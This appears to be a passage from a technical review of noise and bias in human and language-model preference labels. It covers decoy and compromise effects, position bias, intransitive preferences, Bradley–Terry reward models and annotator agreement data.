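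Annotators usually earn a flat amount per label or per hour. Taken literally, the Shannon model predicts that people with nothing to gain from accuracy will guess, but the students in Nairobi didn't. On flat pay they spent about as long on each problem as they did for $1.30, and their success rate was only about three percentage points lower, although the flat-pay problems always came first, which makes the comparison less reliable. Camerer and Hogarth note that volunteers often want to do well anyway, and warn against assuming the same of people who have less choice about taking part. Someone who labels answers all day, and earns more per hour by working faster, may be less like those students.

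Camerer and Hogarth cite a 1998 review of 47 studies of how pay affects work, many of them on clerical tasks such as coding items. Of these, 41 measured how much people produced, and most found that pay increased it. Only six measured quality, and the effects were weak. A bonus for each label could therefore produce more labels without making them more accurate.

Paying for accuracy requires knowing which label is correct. A developer can pay for accuracy on test questions with known answers, but people probably need the least help on those questions. Rewarding agreement with other annotators doesn't require a known answer, but it also rewards an annotator for repeating a mistake she expects the others to make.

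People can also report different preferences when their choices have no consequences for them. In one experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31% of people said they would buy a product, such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% did when they had to pay. Similarly, an annotator who never has to use the answers she compares might choose the one she thinks she ought to like, and more careful reading would not correct that.

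Simulated judges that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, such as B-Pref's Stoc teacher, don't distinguish the judge's stakes from the user's. They rarely err when the value gap is large, which may be realistic when an annotator can see the difference and cares about it. But if one of two long answers has a wrong dose in the middle, the value gap is very large for the patient, while an annotator on flat pay has little reason to check the dose and may not notice any gap. A simulator that derives its errors from the true value gap would almost never prefer the answer with the wrong dose.

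## Experiments on how other options and presentation order change choices

In psychology, a context effect occurs when a third option changes how people choose between the first two. The three best-known context effects all violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property of Luce's rule that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Some also violate regularity, the principle that adding an option can't increase how often people choose an existing one.

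### Similar options share their support

The similarity effect explains the red and blue bus example. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, credit it partly to Amos Tversky's 1972 work and illustrate it with cars. Suppose 55% of buyers choose a high-quality car over an economical one, and then a second, very similar high-quality car goes on sale. The two similar cars get 27.5% each, and the economical car keeps its 45% and becomes the most popular. Luce's rule would give each high-quality car 35.5% and the economical one 29%. The example violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it satisfies regularity because no existing car's share rises.

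As with the buses, labels that record only each buyer's favourite would distort the comparison between the original two cars. Full rankings can avoid this. If the buyers who care about quality rank both high-quality cars at the top, 55% of all buyers still place the original one above the economical car, as in a direct comparison.

### A worse option that helps a better one

In the attraction effect, adding a new option raises the share of people who choose the existing option it most resembles. The new option, called a decoy, is worse than that option in at least one respect and better in none, but it is better than the other original option in some respect. Huber, Payne and Puto tested this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) with 153 business students and six kinds of product, each described by two numbers. One choice was between a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a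 quality rating of 50 and one at $2.60 with a rating of 70. A third six-pack at $1.80 with a rating of 40 is a decoy for the first. Decoys raised the share of the product they were meant to favour in 18 of 24 cases, by 9.2 percentage points on average, although students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time.

*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found larger effects among 372 students. The table shows their choices between a comfortable car and an economical one.

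| Cars on offer | Comfortable (ride 83, 24 mpg) | Economical (ride 73, 33 mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| These two only | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a car with ride 80, 24 mpg | 62% | 33% |
| Plus a car with ride 70, 33 mpg | 23% | 76% |

Each decoy raised the share of the car that dominates it, which violates regularity. The first decoy also reversed the majority. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices between the two original cars would score the economical car higher in the first and third rows and the comfortable car higher in the second.

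A decoy's influence can be hard to spot among ordinary inconsistency. Huber and colleagues asked 93 of their students to choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. Excluding the few cases in which a student had picked a decoy, 109 of 541 choices changed. This 20% switching rate is typical of repeated choices between gambles, so it would not by itself suggest a bias. But in 69 of the changes, the student chose the dominating product when the decoy was present and the other product when it was absent, while only 40 changes went the other way. The difference of 29 is about 5% of all the choices. The dominating product's share differed by three points between the two sessions. Huber and colleagues suspect that students repeated their earlier answers, which would have carried the decoy's influence into the second session.

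Simonson suggests that decoys affect choices because people look for reasons to pick one option over another. Someone deciding between a comfortable car and an economical one can justify choosing the comfortable car by pointing out that it is clearly better than the decoy. To test this, he told one group of students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them, and told another group that their choices would be confidential. He then compared the share of students who chose each product when it dominated the decoy with the share who chose it when its rival did. Across two cars and two beers, the average difference was 24 percentage points in the confidential group and 41 in the group that expected to be evaluated.

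The students who expected to be judged also took longer to complete the questionnaire, 25.7 minutes compared with 23.0 for the others. Accountability made them more careful but also more susceptible to the decoy. Asking annotators to justify their labels might have the same effects, since they might favor reasons that are easy to state over good ones.

### The pull of the middle option

In the compromise effect, an option gains support when it lies between two others. In Simonson's clearest example, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. They also saw batteries that they could not choose.

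| Unavailable battery also shown | 12 hours, 2% | 14 hours, 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, 0% | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% | 40% | 60% |

Each unavailable battery made its neighbour the middle option, and a majority chose that neighbour. Luce's rule predicts the same shares in both rows, because the available batteries are the same. The third battery also can't have taken support from the others, since nobody could pick it.

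When all three options are available, the added option takes some of the choices, and the middle option's overall share may fall. McCausland and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak form of the effect, which requires only that the middle option gain relative to each of the others. The weak form violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but regularity fails only if the middle option's total share also rises.

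In Simonson's experiments with five kinds of product, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option than when it was an extreme one. The gain was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases. One exception was a mouthwash that won 47% of choices as the middle option. As an extreme option, it won 11% in one set and 52% in another. Expecting to be judged did not reliably strengthen the preference for middle options, although it had done so in a pilot study with 147 students.

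According to Roe and colleagues, people favour compromises even when they see all three options together before seeing any of the pairs, so practice on the pairs can't be the cause.

### Numbers, photographs and tastes

Almost all of these experiments described each product with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected the attraction effect depended on describing products this way. They ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms or compared familiar brands, and none showed the effect. In some, the decoy seemed to harm the option it resembled. Offering diluted grape Kool-Aid alongside normal grape and cherry lowered the share of people choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The share choosing one bottled water fell significantly, from 70% to 52%,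 when people also saw an unappealing brand called Duck Fart.

These 19 studies are less decisive than their number suggests. Some were small, and not every decoy was plainly worse. In one study, the decoy was a store-brand orange juice that cost 20 cents less than the target brand, and 13% of people chose it. A decoy such as a mouldy orange might also put people off oranges altogether.

Frederick and colleagues' experiments with gambles are more convincing, because they changed only how people saw the chance of winning. In the first, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507. Some people saw the chances as numbers and others as shaded areas on a wheel. A second experiment with 791 people used smaller prizes. The table gives the share choosing the riskier gamble.

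| Experiment and display | No decoy | Decoy present |
|---|---|---|
| First, numbers | 14% | 28% |
| First, wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second, numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Second, wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy had a large effect with numbers and almost none with wheels, although the samples may have been too small to detect an effect of a few points. In a third experiment, Frederick and colleagues had half of the participants estimate the wheels' probabilities before choosing. Their estimates were accurate on average, but there was still no attraction effect.

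In the "no decoy" column, showing the gambles as wheels instead of numbers raised the riskier gamble's share by 10 points in the first experiment and 13 in the second. This effect was nearly as large as the decoy's effect when people saw numbers.

Lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the attraction effect. Simonson cites two studies in which people actually played one of the gambles they had chosen, and they still favoured gambles that dominated a decoy. The effect seems real but narrower than the early experiments implied. Reading a long answer is more like tasting a drink than comparing two ratings, so decoys may influence annotators less than they influenced choices between Simonson's cars. A poor near-copy could even make people less likely to choose the better version. But these experiments all used products and gambles, so they can't show what happens when people judge AI answers.

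### Dividing by the other values

One proposed mechanism comes from neuroscience. In divisive normalization, the brain represents an option's value relative to the values of everything on offer:

scaled value of A = v(A) / (σ + sum of the values of all the options present)

Here σ is a positive constant. The model then adds random noise of a fixed size to each scaled value, and the person picks the option with the highest result. Suppose A is worth 6, B is worth 4 and σ is 2. With only these two options, the scaled values are 0.50 and 0.33. A third option worth 8 lowers them to 0.30 and 0.20, and the smaller gap is easier for noise to reverse. If 84% of people chose A from the pair, about 73% of those who chose A or B from the set of three would choose A.

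Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, allow the divisor to depend on the set in any way. They prove that the resulting choices are identical to those of a person who weighs the benefit of choosing well against the cost of being precise, where the cost per unit of precision varies with the set. The model resembles rational inattention, but the cost is for reducing randomness in the choice itself rather than for learning what the options are worth. They also show that the model can violate regularity.

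However, it can't explain Simonson's car results. Dividing all the values by the same number never changes their order, so the more valuable car should be chosen more often in every set. In the version that divides by the sum, every new option with a positive value should also bring the original two closer to an even split, but the second decoy moved the split between the cars further from even.

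*Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) avoids both problems by comparing options one attribute at a time. An option's value is the sum of

x / (x + y)

over every attribute and every other option, where x is the option's own score on the attribute and y is the other's. Suppose one answer scores 4 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, and another scores 2 and 4. Each gets 4/6 + 2/6 = 1 from the comparison with the other. Now add a decoy that scores 4 and 1. The first answer gains 4/8 + 2/3 = 1.17 and the second gains 2/6 + 4/5 = 1.13, so the first moves ahead.

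A decoy that scores 3 and 2 produces a much smaller lead, 1.071 to 1.067. Huber and colleagues found the same order. Decoys that were worse on the favoured product's weak attribute raised its share by 13 points, compared with four for decoys that were worse on its strong attribute. But the prediction depends on how a modeller scales the attributes. If the modeller enters Simonson's ride ratings and miles per gallon without rescaling them, the formula predicts that the comfortable car's decoy would help the economical car.

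It has been difficult to explain all three effects with one theory. Roe and colleagues point out that Tversky's 1972 model explains similarity but satisfies regularity, which rules out attraction. A later model by Tversky and Simonson explains attraction and compromise but not similarity. Roe and colleagues' theory accounts for all three. It proposes that a person's attention moves between attributes, and that comparisons on each attribute add to or subtract from the preference for every option until one is chosen.

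### Left or right, first or second

An answer's position on the screen can also affect whether an annotator picks it. Suppose an annotator picks the left answer without reading on 20% of pairs. If the developer places the answers at random, these choices amount to guesses and affect the label frequencies as a 10% flip rate would. The errors are random only because the developer randomised the positions. If the newer model's answer always appeared on the left, all of these choices would go to the newer model.

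A milder bias could add a fixed bonus to the score of whichever answer is on the left. If A leads by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale and the bonus is 0.5, an annotator chooses A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. With random placement, the average is 72%, close to the 73% expected without the bonus. If two answers are equally good, annotators choose the left one 62% of the time, but random placement gives each answer an equal chance of winning. Position still decides some individual labels. A developer can estimate the bonus from how often the left answer wins across randomly placed pairs.

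People who read from left to right usually read the left answer first, so swapping the answers' sides can't separate a bias towards one side from a bias towards the answer read first. Showing the answers one at a time would separate the two biases.

Earlier items can also shift a judgement. Frederick and colleagues give the example of a tepid and a warm bucket of water, which seem more alike to someone who has just felt a hot one. If an excellent previous answer makes the next two look worse by the same amount, their ratings fall but the choice between them stays the same, which is an advantage of pairwise labels. If it makes them look more alike, labels on that pair become noisier. Contrast within the pair is harder to avoid, because the annotator may judge the second answer against the first.

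### Ranking several answers at once

Annotators who compare a single pair see no other options, but some developers ask them to rank four or more answers and then split each ranking into pairs. Four answers give six preference labels. If an annotator is fooled by the worst answer and ranks it first, but ranks the others correctly, three of the six labels are wrong and all three favour the same answer. Random flips would spread the errors across different answers.

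Rankings also can't contain cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If a benchmark derives pairwise labels from rankings of three answers and flips each label independently with a probability of 20%, 16% of the sets will contain a cycle, which no annotator could have produced by ranking the answers.

Context effects can influence the label on answers A and B when the annotator also saw C and D. If answers produced the same effects as Simonson's cars, annotators in two batches could give the same pair opposite labels only because the other answers differed. A developer could check for this by showing some of the same pairs alone and comparing the labels.

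A reward model can produce a similar reversal even if context doesn't affect any judge's choices. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats red by three votes to two. But if everyone labels all three pairs, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of labels for each pair ranks the options by total wins, so it scores red highest. The best fit gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although 60% of the direct labels favour blue.

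Green acts like a decoy here, because everyone ranks red above it but only three people rank blue above it. In a true attraction effect, the labels comparing red with blue would shift towards red when green was present. In this example those labels stay at three to two, and the reversal comes entirely from fitting one score per colour to labels from people who disagree.

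## Experiments on intransitive preferences

A judge has intransitive preferences if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. If people often hold such preferences, a reward model that gives each answer one score will misrepresent them even when every label accurately reports what the judge prefers. But ordinary mistakes also produce cycles, and researchers have argued for decades about how to distinguish them from intransitive preferences.

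### Cycles from chance alone

Suppose a judge truly ranks three answers A, B, C. She labels each pair once and flips each label with probability e. Her labels form a cycle if she gets only the pair A and C wrong, or if she gets that pair right and the other two wrong:

P(cycle) = e(1−e)² + e²(1−e) = e(1−e)

If a person has transitive preferences but errs on each comparison independently with probability e, her choices among three items form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). This is 9% at e = 0.1, 16% at e = 0.2 and 25% if she guesses every time, so a count of cycles alone doesn't show that her preferences are intransitive.

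Some researchers have instead compared how often cycles occur in each of the two possible directions and treated a surplus of one as evidence of intransitive preferences. But at e = 0.2 the two terms in the formula are 12.8% and 3.2%, so random flips alone produce one direction four times as often as the other. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would produce both equally often, so a surplus is evidence against Bradley–Terry but not against a true order.

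The number of cycles also depends on which pairs the errors fall on. A Bradley–Terry judge who chooses A over B and B over C 80% of the time each will choose A over C 94% of the time. Her average error rate is 15%, and her labels form a cycle 7.5% of the time. Random flips at the same average rate would produce cycles 13% of the time, because they reverse the clear pair, A and C, as often as the two closer ones. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give an extreme case with 102 ranked options. Reversing one label between options two places apart creates a single cycle, while reversing the label between the best and the worst creates 100.

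### Tversky's experiment

The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences comes from an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, each with one prize, and the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40. Tversky argued that some people ignore a small difference in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference is large. Someone who follows this rule prefers each gamble to the next one in the series, but prefers the last to the first.

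Participants faced each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between. Tversky treated the gamble a person chose more often in each pair as the one they preferred, and found people whose preferences formed cycles. However, he had chosen the eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices in a screening task, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one of the violations of transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the following decades and fewer than 25 of this correction.

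They also dispute that a majority cycle shows intransitive preferences, because a person who switches among transitive orders can produce one. In their example, a student's adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks whichever of two meeting places is closer to where she has just taught. Over the three days, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices form a cycle for the same reason as those of the judge who cares most about accuracy, brevity or tone on different days.

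Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a condition that does hold for anyone who switches among transitive orders. Such a person must choose A over C with probability at least p + q − 1, where p and q are the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated this condition, but only one violation was statistically significant.

The team then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They added a set of gambles with equal average payouts and a set with prizes such as movie rentals, giving 54 sets of results. The condition failed in 18 of them, but the failure was statistically significant in only two, both from the same student. Counting cycles would have led to different conclusions. One student's choices formed cycles in 49 of 200 sets of three gambles, about as many as coin tosses would produce, yet met the condition exactly.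 The student who significantly broke the condition had only 29 cycles on Tversky's gambles.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitivity was weak, but objected that this condition can't settle the question either, because it uses only the share of choices on each pair, and very different people can produce the same shares. The table adapts two examples from that paper and one from a later paper by Birnbaum.

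| Judge | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | At least p + q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches equally among the orders ABC, BCA and CAB | 67% | 67% | 33% | Violated | Met |
| Always holds a cycle, in one direction two-thirds of the time and in the other direction one-third | 67% | 67% | 33% | Violated | Met |
| Always ranks A, B, C, but errs on 10%, 10% and 30% of choices | 90% | 90% | 70% | Met | Violated |

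The first judge is never intransitive and the second always is, but their shares are identical. The third judge has one fixed order and fails the condition only because she makes most of her errors on A and C, the pair furthest apart in her ranking. This could happen if A and C were unusually hard to compare.

### Separating slips from preferences by repetition

Birnbaum's alternative is to show each pair twice within a short session and record which answers occur together. This is the true-and-error model, which also separated slips from mistaken preferences on the disguised gambles. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a session, though they may change between sessions and may be cyclic. Each answer then flips independently, at an error rate e that depends on the pair. If p is the probability that she truly prefers A to B in a given session,

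P(A both times) = p(1−e)² + (1−p)e²

A researcher can work out e from how often people change their answer to a repeated question within a session, and then use this formula to estimate p.

Researchers can also use repeated choices to separate accidental cycles from real ones. With an error rate of e = 0.2 on every pair, a judge who truly ranks A, B, C will choose A over B, B over C and C over A 12.8% of the time, but will do so on both repetitions only 1.6% of the time. A judge who truly holds that cycle will report it twice 26% of the time. To test for transitivity, researchers fit the model with all eight possible patterns of preference on three pairs, then remove the two cyclic patterns and check whether the fit gets significantly worse.

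Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, applied this test to gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed to produce cycles. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, as in this set:

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | $15, $15, $3 |
| Y | $10, $10, $10 |
| Z | $27, $5, $5 |

If each gamble is drawn separately, X beats Y two-thirds of the time, Y beats Z two-thirds of the time, and Z beats X five-ninths of the time. Anyone who picks the likelier winner will choose in a cycle, taking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. From the data in Butler and Pogrebna's own experiment with 100 people, Birnbaum estimated that 11% of the true patterns were this cycle and 18% were the opposite one.

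In the new experiment, 24 students completed 30 sessions each, so they faced every pair 60 times. Birnbaum excluded two who had answered almost at random. For 20 of the other 22, the most common pattern was transitive, usually a preference for the gamble with the narrower range of prizes. But seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. One apparently picked the gamble more likely to win throughout and had cyclic preferences in an estimated 95% of cases. Another mostly chose transitively for the first 21 sessions, then repeated the same cycle without exception in the last eight. This student's overall choice shares met the p + q − 1 condition for all four sets of gambles, so the earlier test would have missed the cycle.

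In total, about 14% of the estimated true patterns were cyclic. Most people made transitive choices most of the time, even with gambles chosen to provoke cycles, but a few did not.

This result depends on the assumption that preferences stay fixed within a session. Suppose a person instead picks one of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB at random for each choice. Her answers are then independent, and the true-and-error model fits them perfectly as one fixed cycle with an error rate of one-third. The model would therefore classify her as intransitive, even though every order she uses is transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues, by contrast, assume that repeated choices are independent, which is the main reason they and Birnbaum interpret similar data differently.

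The evidence favours Birnbaum on this point. Twelve of the 22 students made choices that departed significantly from independence, and 21 tended to answer more similarly in sessions that were closer together. Still, the answers of three students, including the one who switched to a cycle, also departed significantly from the true-and-error model.

### Prices and response times

Other researchers attribute a much larger share of cycles to real preferences. Loomes and colleagues had 274 students at three Spanish universities do three kinds of task, six times each over two sessions. The students chose between gambles. For each gamble, they also named a sure sum of money they considered equally good and, in a separate task, a chance of winning €120 they considered equally good. The table gives the average answers for three of the six gambles.

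| Gamble | Equally good sure sum | Equally good chance of €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of €84 | €20.93 | 18% |
| 55% chance of €36 | €17.48 | 25% |
| 80% chance of €22 | €15.09 | 28% |

The cash sums rank the gambles from top to bottom, and the chances of €120 rank them from bottom to top. If someone thinks the first gamble is worth more cash than the second but a smaller chance of €120, her preferences form a cycle through the cash and the €120 gambles. Judging by median answers, 148 students did this with the first two gambles, and none did the reverse. Across six pairs of gambles, 58% to 68% of students gave answers on the three tasks that didn't fit any single order.

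A few careless answers can't explain this, because each median summarises six answers. But these cycles combine answers from different tasks. When people chose directly between these three gambles, most choices in every pair went to the safer option, which gives a transitive order. Loomes and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that questions about cash might bring out a person's bolder moods and questions about chances her more cautious ones, so that each answer still comes from a transitive order. For preference data, the study is mainly a warning about combining ratings with comparisons, since the two may disagree even if nobody makes a mistake.

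Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked for real cycles in the choices themselves, with the help of response times. Since slips are more common on close, slow decisions, a cycle caused by slips should include some slow choices. Their formal test compares two probabilities for every time limit t:

P(chooses A within time t) ≥ P(chooses B within time t)

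They prove that if this holds at every t, the person prefers A to B on average, whatever the shape of the noise. The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero and that people choose faster when their preference at that moment is stronger. They count a cycle as real if the test identifies a preference on every pair in it.

They applied the test to two existing experiments on gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30. The test could identify every preference in only 21% of the possible loops of gambles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of the loops where it could, 19% were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. In the second experiment, the share of cyclic loops ranged from zero to half across individuals.

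One participant in that experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and chose the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. But the same participant chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. The participant went by the chance of winning when the gambles were close and by the prize when they were further apart, which is the opposite of the rule Tversky proposed.

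Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain the cycles they identified. That is true only if response times measure strength of preference, as the adviser in the earlier example shows. On each pair, she makes her less frequent choice only when one option is the nearest of the three places and the other is the furthest. If she chooses faster when the distances differ more, these choices will be her fastest, the condition will fail on at least one pair, and the test will correctly not classify her as intransitive. If she answers equally fast whatever the distances, the condition will hold on all three pairs and the test will wrongly find a cycle.

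The theorem also concerns exact probabilities, which 20 repetitions estimate only roughly. The 60% in the example is 12 choices out of 20, and someone with no preference would have about a 25% chance of choosing a given option at least 12 times.

The three groups of researchers also mean different things by a true preference. Regenwetter and colleagues accept transitivity whenever some mixture of preference orders could have produced the observed choice shares. Birnbaum looks for patterns that a person repeats within a session. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues average a person's preferences over the whole experiment. A person whose preferences change from day to day could be transitive by one of these standards and intransitive by another.

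### What a Bradley–Terry model learns from a cycle

Preferences form a cycle when answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If every pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons.

If the numbers are unequal, the model may learn an order that nobody holds. With three times as many labels on A and B as on each of the other pairs, the best fit is as follows:

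| Pair | Share of labels | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 60% |
| B over C | 67% | 45% |
| C over A | 67% | 45% |

The model now ranks the answers A, C, B. This ranking contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs, and it isn't one of the orders (ABC, BCA and CAB) that could have produced the labels. The developer's choice of which pairs to label determined the ranking. Random flips around one true order don't cause this problem.

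### Cycles made by pooling people

Pooling labels from judges with different fixed rankings can produce the same cycle, a voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. A majority vote doesn't help, because with enough judges it makes the cycle certain.

To find out whether a cycle exists within a person, a developer needs the same judge to label all three pairs. Suppose judges are equally divided among the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A single judge who labels all three pairs never produces a cycle. If three judges picked at random label one pair each, the probability of a cycle is

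(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3

That rate is higher than the 25% that coin tosses would produce. If judges share one order and each label is flipped at random with probability e, the rate of cycles is e(1−e), whether one judge labels all three pairs or three judges label one each. A much higher rate of cycles when the labels come from different judges than when they come from one therefore points to disagreement between judges, but a developer can see this only if the dataset records who gave each label.

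Pooled results from experiments are mostly consistent with people who each have transitive preferences but disagree with one another. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier studies. Only 12 sets violated the p + q − 1 condition. Four of those violations were statistically significant, about as many as one would expect by chance.

### Cycles in language models' choices

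Language models also act as judges and supply preference labels, so their consistency matters. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models. For each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a list of 50 items. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which US city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. In the fourth task, taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers repeated each comparison with four versions of the prompt and with the items in both orders.

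They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, rather than counting cycles. They then simulated judges whose choices depended only on the gap between two items' overall win rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed shortfalls were larger than sampling error could produce in these simulations. The excess remained when they looked at one prompt and one presentation order at a time. Adding random flips to a Bradley–Terry model can't explain it either.

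Some of the violations were cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several preference orders and uses one of them for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with some random guessing, and estimated the effective number of orders behind the choices.

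| Judge | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The mixture usually predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives tasks. But multiple orders can't fully explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity. One order was enough to fit the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B on three of the tasks, and those choices still violated it significantly on all three. Similarity between items could produce such violations without any cycle, as with the two bicycles and the pony. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this kind of correlated noise from multiple orders.

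They also fitted the mixture to pooled human answers from the Moral Machine. In the largest component, with 59% of the weight, choices tended to protect children and pregnant women, while in another, with 26%, they tended to protect doctors and executives. The two components could reflect different groups of people or different moods of the same people, since pooled choices look the same either way.

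On factual questions, the extra orders are mistakes that a model makes consistently. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main order placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st. Two of its other orders, which together made up 41% of the mixture, placed it third. Sampling more answers would show how often the model uses each order but would not correct Denver's place in any of them.

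## What records of human annotation show about errors

In the experiments on lines and gambles, researchers chose every pair and often knew the right answer. Developers who collect preference labels usually don't know the right answer, so they compare each label with other people's labels, the same person's earlier answer, or a model's prediction. These checks measure different things, which is one reason published noise rates vary widely.

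### Agreement and voting

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), gives unusually detailed records of human annotation. The researchers paid labelers by the hour to compare short summaries of Reddit posts, trained them to match the researchers' own judgements and dismissed the weakest. They also labeled some pairs themselves. The least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers on about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained model. The most proficient agreed on about 85% of the easiest pairs, in which one summary came from a weaker model and the other from the post's author.

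Those two figures reflect differences in both skill and difficulty, but the researchers' agreement with one another varied almost as much, from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest. If each pair has one right answer and researchers err independently, their error rates were about 23% on the hardest pairs and 11% on the easiest, a difference that a single flip rate would not produce. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, either because someone had missed something or because one persuaded the other.

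Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair. Where they had enough labels, they took the most common answer from three labelers, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeler independently matched the researchers on 72% of pairs, a vote of three should have matched them on

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

or 81% of pairs. The missing four points could be a sign of shared mistakes, which a vote can't remove.

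However, this calculation treats the researchers as always right. On one set of pairs they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, give or take four points. With independent errors, each researcher would then be right about 83.9% of the time. A labeler who matches such a researcher 72% of the time is right about 82.4% of the time, and a vote of three such labelers is right 91.8% of the time. The vote would match a researcher when both are right or both are wrong:

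0.918 × 0.839 + 0.082 × 0.161 = 0.78

That is within a point of the observed 77%, so the vote provides little evidence of shared mistakes.

Uneven difficulty also reduces the benefit of voting, even without shared bias. If labelers agreed with the researchers 94% of the time on half the pairs and guessed on the rest, they would still average 72%, but a majority vote of three labelers would reach only 74%. A single voting result therefore can't distinguish uneven difficulty from shared bias.

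### When one person rates similar texts

Agreement between people can't show whether each person is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in individual people's scores in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treated prompts with similar embeddings as similar. They counted a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points.

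| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56% | 37% |

Not all of these inconsistent pairs are contradictions. In PRISM, the researchers matched only the prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, and someone may reasonably score different answers differently. A robustness check in the same paper lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain why the two results differ. Neither result is a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

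The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to score the two prompts differently in four of the pairs. In one such pair, for example, one prompt was about how a school records grades and the other was about what personal details it keeps. The researchers judged the other three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words.

| Equivalent requests | Average scores for the two wordings | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
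|---|---|---|
| Facts about Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The last two rows have similar rates of inconsistency but different patterns. On the app prompts, large differences in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, as random errors would. On the reactor prompts, one wording scored 15 points higher on average, so adding more annotators would not remove the difference. That difference may not be an error, though, because the lower-scoring prompt asked how to "maximize reactor power output", which could sound less malicious than the other prompt's request to raise reactivity while "ignoring alarms".

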